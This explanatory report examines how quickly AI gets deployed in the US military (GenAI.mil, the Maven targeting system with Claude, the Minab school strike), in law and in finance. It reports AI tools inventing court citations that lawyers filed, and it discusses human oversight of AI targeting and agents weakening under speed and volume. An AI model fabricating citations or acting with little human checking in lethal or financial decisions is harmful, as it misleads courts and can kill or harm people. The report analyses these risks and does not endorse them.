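The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys, tests, authorizes and uses its own AI systems, so its leaders can shorten much of the deployment gap by giving orders, as they tried to do in 2026. A hospital that wants new diagnostic software, by contrast, usually has to wait for a regulator and an insurer. The best-dated military records come from an office platform for commercial chatbots, where most mistakes do little harm. The records on targeting are weaker because the work is secret and many of the figures come from officials and suppliers who want the systems to look good.

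### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Staff can use it for information that is sensitive but not classified. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a target of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers (Department of War, 2026).

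Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost twice as long. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* reports that commercial customers got it in February 2026 and GenAI.mil users in April, eight weeks later. But Pentagon users had a preview version for several weeks before that, so some may have used the model within 30 days. In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored, Google staff say that a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached the platform on the day of its public release.

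ChatGPT took much longer to deploy. It went live on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) made the plan public on 9 February. An OpenAI official had expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, which was not OpenAI's newest model. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon.

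| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | General access on GenAI.mil, April 2026 | 8 weeks (less for the preview) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public release | Access on GenAI.mil | none, according to Google staff |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's announcement, 9 February 2026 | Access on GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok | Agreement with the Pentagon, about December 2025 | Access on GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | over 8 months |
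| Claude | Pentagon's plan to add it, December 2025 | Not on GenAI.mil by September 2026 | over 8 months so far |

Only the two Gemini delays are measured from a model's release, so only they can be compared directly with the 30-day target. The other delays measure how long a new supplier takes to join the platform. Joining takes more than half a year, but updates from a supplier that has already joined seem to take weeks at most. The Pentagon first offered a general-purpose chatbot to its whole workforce three years after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022.

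Same-day access also leaves outside researchers no time to find a model's faults before military staff can use it. The Pentagon may have tested an early copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only if Google supplied one.

### How many people use it, and for what

The user counts for GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile, and some were probably out of date when officials used them. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said that it had a million users within a month. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* put the count at just over a million almost two months after launch. Officials said 1.3 million in April, and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) repeated that figure in May, as did Hegseth in June. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), reported over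 1.6 million on 26 June. By the start of July, its head, Cameron Stanley, was saying 1.7 million, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Pentagon gave the same number on 31 August.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people use AI "every day". The number of prompts makes this hard to believe. Users had sent about 77 million prompts by June, when GenAI.mil was six months old. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would have sent that many in 51 days. The average across 1.3 million users was 59 prompts each, or a little over two a week. Use was rising, since the total had been 57 million in May, but Michael's figure probably counts everyone who had ever logged in.

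GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users are 57% of the workforce if it numbers 3 million, as most announcements say, but 49% if it numbers 3.5 million, as Michael says. The growth was not entirely voluntary, because Hegseth had told everyone in the department to log in and use the platform, though the Pentagon's chief data officer called the growth "organic". The Navy made GenAI.mil the required platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work and gave its commands until 30 April to switch, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

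Most of the uses officials describe are administrative. Michael mentioned job descriptions and reports to Congress, and other examples include a personnel database for Navy recruiters and statements of work for a laboratory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work who says most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the platform's models for combat.

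The example closest to military operations is an order that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, and the Pentagon told Congress that a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months. The comparison doesn't cover the quality of the order. The stakes were also lower than in a war, where a bad order could kill people. GenAI.mil is good evidence of how fast an army can give its office staff a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about high-stakes use.

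### From Project Maven to the war in Iran

The best-documented system in high-stakes use is the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces find and strike targets. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project used computer vision to pick out objects of interest. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took over. Palantir's software gradually grew from a tool for watching video into a shared map of the battlefield.

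*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was already feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a target and compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

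In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. This demonstrated only a narrow capability, because an exercise can test speed much more easily than it can test whether a target in a real city has been identified correctly.

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks through Palantir's software. Accounts differ on how much Claude does there. An anonymous official from the agency that analyzes satellite images said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps people operate the rest of the system and doesn't directly recommend targets. But Klare's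 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each round of strikes.

The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. According to press reports, the forces used Claude through Maven.

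The deployment gap for this use was nearly nine years measured from the founding of Project Maven, at least two years from the first of the exercises, or under 16 months from the announcement about Claude. Founding a project doesn't demonstrate capability, so the nine years include most of the time it took to invent the system. The 16 months measure how quickly Palantir and the Pentagon could add a new component to a system that thousands of people already used.

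People still make several targeting decisions. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reports that a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. Specialists then match weapons to targets, a lawyer explains the likely consequences, and planners turn the results into orders. Maven speeds up some of these steps. Analysts are supposed to check the computer's labels, and Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

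It is less clear whether people or AI propose the targets. Michael says that a specialist group draws up the lists "independent of AI" and that AI then helps decide when and how to strike. This is hard to reconcile with Klare's description. Both could be right if people wrote the lists before the war and the system found or reordered targets once the fighting started. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in the campaign remains unclear.

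The number of strikes gives some idea of the pressure on reviewers. For example, 20 people working for 24 hours would have 480 hours between them, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Central Command probably had many more people, and intelligence staff could have checked many targets before the war. But reviewers would have had only the remaining time to check targets that appeared during the fighting.

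Maven kept spreading after the campaign's opening weeks. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior official says the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and credits the war. The number had been growing at least as fast in percentage terms before the war, from about 20,000 in May 2025. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered the military to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon also asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027.

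### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The building was once part of the military base next door. According to the preliminary findings, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change. The mistake in the records was therefore at least about ten years old, much older than Maven's language model.

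AI's role in the strike has not been established. Klare calls it unclear, but also reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and they blamed people. If Michael's statement about target lists applies to this strike, there was no AI-generated list. RUSI also blames people for relying on old data, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped with some part of the strike, such as tracking the target or choosing the weapon.

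Speed may have contributed even if the data was old. A wrong record can mislead a person as easily as a program, but a planner with an afternoon for each target might look at recent images and notice a school that one with a few minutes might miss. Defense One concludes that the military was choosing targets faster than it could verify them. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the failed check. To confirm it, investigators would need to know who reviewed the target, when, and for how long.

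### What shortened the wait

Claude reached classified work before its rivals partly because Anthropic had completed the lengthy government vetting early. A Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Palantir also already had software on classified networks that could connect to a language model. Claude still had an advantage in February 2026, when an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing it quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

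Michael also said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer. Both can be true if most of the technical delay comes before a model is on the network.

Google attributes the speed of its updates on GenAI.mil to the design of its cloud. Many suppliers keep government data in physically separate data centers, which then need their own updates. Google separates the data with software, so government and commercial customers can share the same infrastructure. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it would explain how an update could arrive on the day of its release. ChatGPT needed a separate environment, which the Defense Information Systems Agency had to build. The National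 Security Agency looked for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

Hegseth's memorandum was supposed to remove other causes of delay, including "blockers" in security authorization, testing, certification and contracting. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth also writes that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but he doesn't define alignment. In AI research it means that a system does what people intend, but here it could also mean agreement among the Pentagon's offices.

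The memorandum's effect is easy to overstate. GenAI.mil opened a month before Hegseth issued it, and Claude had by then been on classified networks for more than a year. ChatGPT's 203 days all came afterward. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a Navy lieutenant, finds that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Courtney points out that the new board handles obstacles case by case, so there is still no standard way for one service to accept a model another has approved. Stanley said in the summer that permission could take up to two years. The Pentagon is now testing AI agents that write some of the compliance documents.

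### Testing and the rules on autonomous weapons

A 2024 Pentagon manual requires government testers of AI to use data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a system can't do well just by having seen the answers. But the military services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a program that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance. If the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers don't have to accept or even read the Air Force's results. The lack of a shared standard therefore adds delay and doesn't guarantee that any one test is strict.

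The defense authorization act of December 2025 requires a policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days. It also requires the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties, because they are set by statute. But the Pentagon had until six months after GenAI.mil opened to set up the team, and by then well over a million people had the tool.

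The checks that delayed ChatGPT were mostly about security, such as how hard it would be for an attacker to steal data, and don't measure whether a model will summarize an intelligence report correctly. Jonathan Hudgins of Google says in AFCEA's article that every new warfighting capability goes through rigorous testing. That may well be true of weapons, but it is less obvious for a general-purpose model, which staff can use for tasks that no tester thought of.

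The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. This flexible wording leaves room for the degree of autonomy to increase without a formal change in policy. RUSI notes that several Western militaries use similarly flexible wording. The memorandum doesn't mention the directive, although Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the new strategy.

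### Anthropic's two limits

The main resistance to wider military use of Claude came from its developer, Anthropic. The company's contracts had always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, while negotiating Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In his memorandum, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

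Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. By his account, the capability didn't exist yet, so deployment wasn't lagging behind it. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but objected to a supplier having a veto. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide, and it didn't establish what Claude could do. The limits were also a weak safety measure, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

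On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. The Iran campaign began the next day, while the phase-out was under way, and press reports describe Claude in use there. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using Claude in their military work.

Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. The court added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Michael responded that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. On 25 September, a federal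 appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge under another statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a conservative policy group, Thayer (2026) says that a company can decline the government's business but that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An army can't plan to rely on a tool that might be unavailable when it's needed. But a developer often knows more than its customers about where a model fails, and a contract that permits every lawful use gives the developer no way to rule out a task that the model can't do safely. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified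 networks.

### Whether slowness is the greater risk

Delaying deployment has drawbacks. If authorization takes two years, staff get a model that its developer has already replaced, perhaps several times. In combat, slow targeting can give a missile launcher time to fire again. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that AI lets commanders sort through data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy can react. Michael argues that it can also help units avoid hitting their own side. Careful testing may not make up for a rival such as China adopting AI sooner.

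These arguments don't apply equally to every use, because the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does. In the memorandum, Hegseth in effect claims that the benefit of speed justifies more errors across the whole department. This seems right for drafting travel forms, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but it could be wrong for choosing which building to bomb.

At a constant error rate, a force that strikes ten times as many targets a day also makes ten times as many mistakes a day. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets includes 13 wrong strikes. Critics expect the error rate to rise as well, because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion when they have little time to check it. A researcher at Chatham House, a London think tank, told a newspaper that human approval could become a formality. This isn't inevitable, since clinicians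 in the Kenyan trial often ignored good advice from their AI tool, but targeting staff under fire may not be as skeptical.

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and said that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. A measure of mission impact could count wrong targets, but the public figures for Maven cover users, staff savings and targets struck. They can't show whether the error rate rose, fell or stayed the same as strikes increased tenfold.

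## Case records in law and finance

A licensed lawyer can start using a new AI tool without asking a regulator, and if the tool makes a serious mistake in court, the judge may describe it in a public ruling. As a result, there are good dates for early use and early failures in law. Bank supervisors expect banks to test a model before relying on it, and banks rarely publish their mistakes. The public record in finance is mostly rules, supervisors' surveys and a few failures too large to conceal.

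### The bar exam and its disputed percentile

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states, which put it at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. A team led by the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito reported a score of 297 for GPT-4. Both GPT-4 scores were above even Arizona's high pass mark, which was 273 according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

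The percentile soon came into dispute. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that the figure near 90 came from February exams in Illinois. Many February test-takers failed the exam the previous July, and they score lower than test-takers in general. Compared with July test-takers, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and, among those who passed, at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the lower estimate.

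This affects what the pass demonstrates but not the date of the capability, because states set their pass marks as scores, not percentiles. GPT-4 did worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, and the essays are closer to a lawyer's work. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that GPT-4 had passed only once, that nobody had repeated the experiment, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training data for outsiders to interpret the score. One of Katz's co-authors, Pablo Arredondo, had also co-founded Casetext, which was selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4.

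### Use in real cases before the exam result

The first deployments in large law firms came slightly before OpenAI published the result, because the suppliers had early access to its technology. The London-based firm Allen & Overy announced on 15 February 2023 that it would give its lawyers Harvey, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. About 3,500 of them had tried it since the previous November. Casetext, another supplier, launched its own assistant on 1 March. These announcements don't show how much work lawyers gave the software, and Allen & Overy told its lawyers to check what it produced.

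On the day of Casetext's launch, a lawyer in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The brief cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, which had been public for only three months. GPT-4 wasn't yet available to the public, so the decisions presumably came from the older model, which had scored near the bottom on the bar exam. The lawyers were therefore relying on a capability that nobody had demonstrated.

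On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers hadn't checked the cases they cited and then stood by them after the airline's lawyers and the court couldn't find them. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. In July 2024, the American Bar Association published a formal opinion that applied lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty to AI. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt of court proceedings. None of the three requires lawyers to get a tool approved before using it.

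### Counting invented citations

The most widely used count of such failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which it considered an unconfirmed allegation. The list had 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

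The quarterly count seems to have started falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may be due to slow reporting, which can create a false trend, as censoring can. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the list had only 690 two weeks before the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as seems likely, Charlotin found most of the other 254 later. The most recent quarters are probably incomplete in the same way, so the drop from 462 to 376 could shrink or disappear as more decisions are found.

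Better tools could also replace one kind of error with another. A lawyer with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and software can do it automatically. But checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Charlotin's list is much less likely to include the subtle mistakes, because a judge who sees only a weak argument has little reason to suspect AI.

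The list can't show how often AI fails in legal work. Federal trial courts in the United States receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, so 2,334 known failures worldwide since 2023 is a small number. Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. But a failure gets onto the list only if somebody notices it and a judge writes about it, and most civil cases settle before that can happen. Successes are even harder to see, because a court has no reason to mention that AI helped write an accurate brief. The cases are good evidence that a use had begun by a certain date, but the number of successful uses is unknown.

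Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Some involve experienced lawyers. A senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, the output of an AI tool built into a search engine entered a criminal case without anyone at the prosecution service having to choose the tool.

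### Legal work without a lawyer's review

Personal liability helps explain both why lawyers began using AI early and why they have been slow to let it work autonomously. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for all of it. The court can fine the lawyer, the client can sue, and the lawyer can lose their license. Courts can therefore let lawyers choose their own tools, much as they let lawyers rely on a junior colleague's draft. But lawyers can't pass this responsibility to software, and if they have to read every case it cites, checking takes up much of the time saved on drafting.

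Software that offers legal services without a lawyer can conflict with US state laws, which generally prohibit anyone without a license from practicing law. In January 2023, the US company DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant in traffic court, through an earpiece, what to say. Its chief executive dropped the plan after warnings of possible prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

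On 6 May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized England's first law firm built around AI, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The announcement came nearly 26 months after GPT-4's exam result.

The regulator made sure that Garfield's software had a narrow role. It can't propose case law, the task most likely to produce an invented citation, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it does. One of the founders, a lawyer, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. If the firm moved to sampling, most of its letters and claims would go out without a lawyer's review.

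People without lawyers had been using AI this way for years. Because people may represent themselves in court, they can file whatever a chatbot writes, and they bear most of the loss if it is wrong. They can also lose the privilege that protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. A federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots aren't privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), so the other side may be able to obtain them.

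Judges also started using AI early. In January 2023, a judge in Colombia included ChatGPT's answers in a ruling about who should pay for an autistic child's treatment. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later explained that members of their staff had used AI to draft them. Judges don't normally pay damages for a wrong decision, so personal liability restrains them less than it restrains lawyers. But they have to publish their reasons, and the losing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

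Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to use, so the parties can also agree to use AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The software analyzes the evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

| Event in law | Date | Time from GPT-4's bar exam result |
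|---|---|---|
| Allen & Overy announces Harvey | February 2023 | 1 month before |
| Brief with invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | March 2023 | 2 weeks before |
| Sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | 3 months |
| American Bar Association's formal opinion | July 2024 | 16 months |
| Announcement of Garfield.Law's authorization | May 2025 | nearly 26 months |
| AI arbitrator with a human signature | November 2025 | nearly 32 months |

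The last two delays include product development time, so they don't measure how long regulators or arbitrators spent deciding. Both also involve first cases, and neither product is close to majority use.

### Trading faster than anyone can check

Long before language models existed, financial firms let programs make decisions without a person checking each one. By early 2010, US regulators estimated that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for at least half of US share trading. Most of the programs followed rules that people had written, so they are poor evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI. But they show how autonomy can spread when speed is profitable and no regulator has to approve each program.

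On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to US share prices. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. In the regulators' account, fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased trading and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones share index was down about 9% at one point and recovered most of the loss within minutes. This became known as the Flash Crash. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the program caused, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader who had been placing fake orders that day.

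The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quickly introduced new curbs. In June 2010, it approved automatic pauses in the trading of large companies' shares when a price moved by 10% in five minutes. In November, it adopted a rule requiring brokers to put automatic limits on orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC relied on other programs to do the checking, as people could not have approved each trade at that speed.

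These limits don't prevent every failure. In August 2012, after the brokers' rule had taken effect, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight bore most of the cost itself and nearly collapsed. A trading firm therefore has good reason to test its programs for faults that would lose it money, but less reason to test them for harm to the rest of the market.

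The Bank of England has a similar worry about newer AI. Its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

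So far, large firms seem reluctant to give these agents control of trades. *英国央行调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. Several of these firms have for years used automated programs that place orders in microseconds, so the report presumably refers to letting newer AI, such as language models, decide what to buy.

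### Explaining a refused loan

Credit scoring is also highly automated. A lender's program can approve or refuse a loan without anyone reading the application. But lenders have often stayed with older statistical methods, partly because US law entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. Telling them that their score was too low isn't enough.

A traditional scorecard makes it easy to identify the main reasons a lender refused an applicant. In an invented example, an applicant gets 180 of 250 points for repaying past debts, 90 of 200 for current debt and 140 of 150 for the length of their credit history. The total is 410, below the lender's minimum of 450. The two main reasons for the refusal are current debt, which lost the applicant 110 points, and past repayments, which lost them 70.

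In a more complex model, the effect of current debt might depend on the applicant's income and dozens of other inputs, so no single input is worth a fixed number of points. Statisticians can estimate how much each input contributed, but two reasonable methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. A lender that uses such a model takes on extra legal risk, so the model's predictions have to be better by enough to justify that risk.

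Lenders can use machine learning despite the duty to explain their decisions. Upstart, a US lending company, uses it and reports that it fully automates about nine in ten of its loans. Lenders that keep older methods may do so because regression works nearly as well, so old credit models aren't necessarily a sign of a long deployment gap. Many lenders have accepted simpler methods in exchange for giving credit models a high degree of autonomy.

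### Model risk management

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that they control model risk, which is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. The main US guidance on managing this risk was issued in 2011, and three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and they compare its outputs with what later happened. Staff keep monitoring the model after the bank starts using it, in case customers or markets change. The reviewers should provide "effective challenge", which means they need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to force changes.

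Validation normally comes before a model's first use, though the guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to start earlier with tighter limits. If a model predicts whether borrowers will default within two years, fully comparing its predictions with outcomes on new loans takes two years. Testing on old loans is faster, but the bank doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Like the court cases, the bank's records show one kind of error much better than the other.

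The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls themselves.

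*Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdraws several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It also says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan, because that duty comes from a separate law.

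The United Kingdom's guidance on banks' models covers the newer systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the harm from a model's weaknesses. Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods wrote to the chancellor that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI.

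UK firms say this kind of review slows them down. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which condenses the Bank of England's account of meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, names cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods as causes of delay. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which can make it hard to apply lighter controls to less important uses. A bank might then review a tool for summarizing meetings almost as strictly as one that helps set loan terms.

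Firms have an interest in lighter rules, so their complaints don't prove that the reviews are excessive. But some of the difficulty is technical. A reviewer can compare a credit model's number with later defaults, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may update it without asking the bank. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms also find human checking under strain as these systems move into core processes. If staff can't keep up with the outputs, a bank has to either limit the work it gives the system or leave some of it without proper review.

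### Chatbots and agents inside banks

Banks took six to 18 months to introduce their first tools based on GPT-4 or similar models. Morgan Stanley, which had worked with OpenAI before GPT-4's release, was among the fastest. In September 2023, six months after the release, it gave its financial advisers an assistant that searches about 100,000 research reports and other documents, though the advisers still decide what to tell clients.

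JPMorgan restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. By August 2024, 17 months after GPT-4's release, it had given more than 60,000 employees its own assistant that used OpenAI's technology, according to CNBC.

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, began using an OpenAI-based assistant to answer customers in early 2024, about ten months after GPT-4's release. Klarna said that within a month the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. In 2025 the chief executive conceded that the company's focus on cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

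None of the three tools was designed to approve loans or make trades. Their dates show how long a bank takes to give access to a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of when it will trust one with its own or its customers' money.

The best evidence on AI use in finance comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The two supervisors caution against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey have changed.

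Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% have AI agents. Most of these agents have little independence:

| What firms use agents for | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Acting with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

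Two percent of 105 is about two firms, so the figure is too imprecise to use as the start of a trend. Firms' plans are more informative. At most 9% expect to use agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year, including those that already do. The survey doesn't cover every firm, but it shows no sign of an imminent move to unchecked use.

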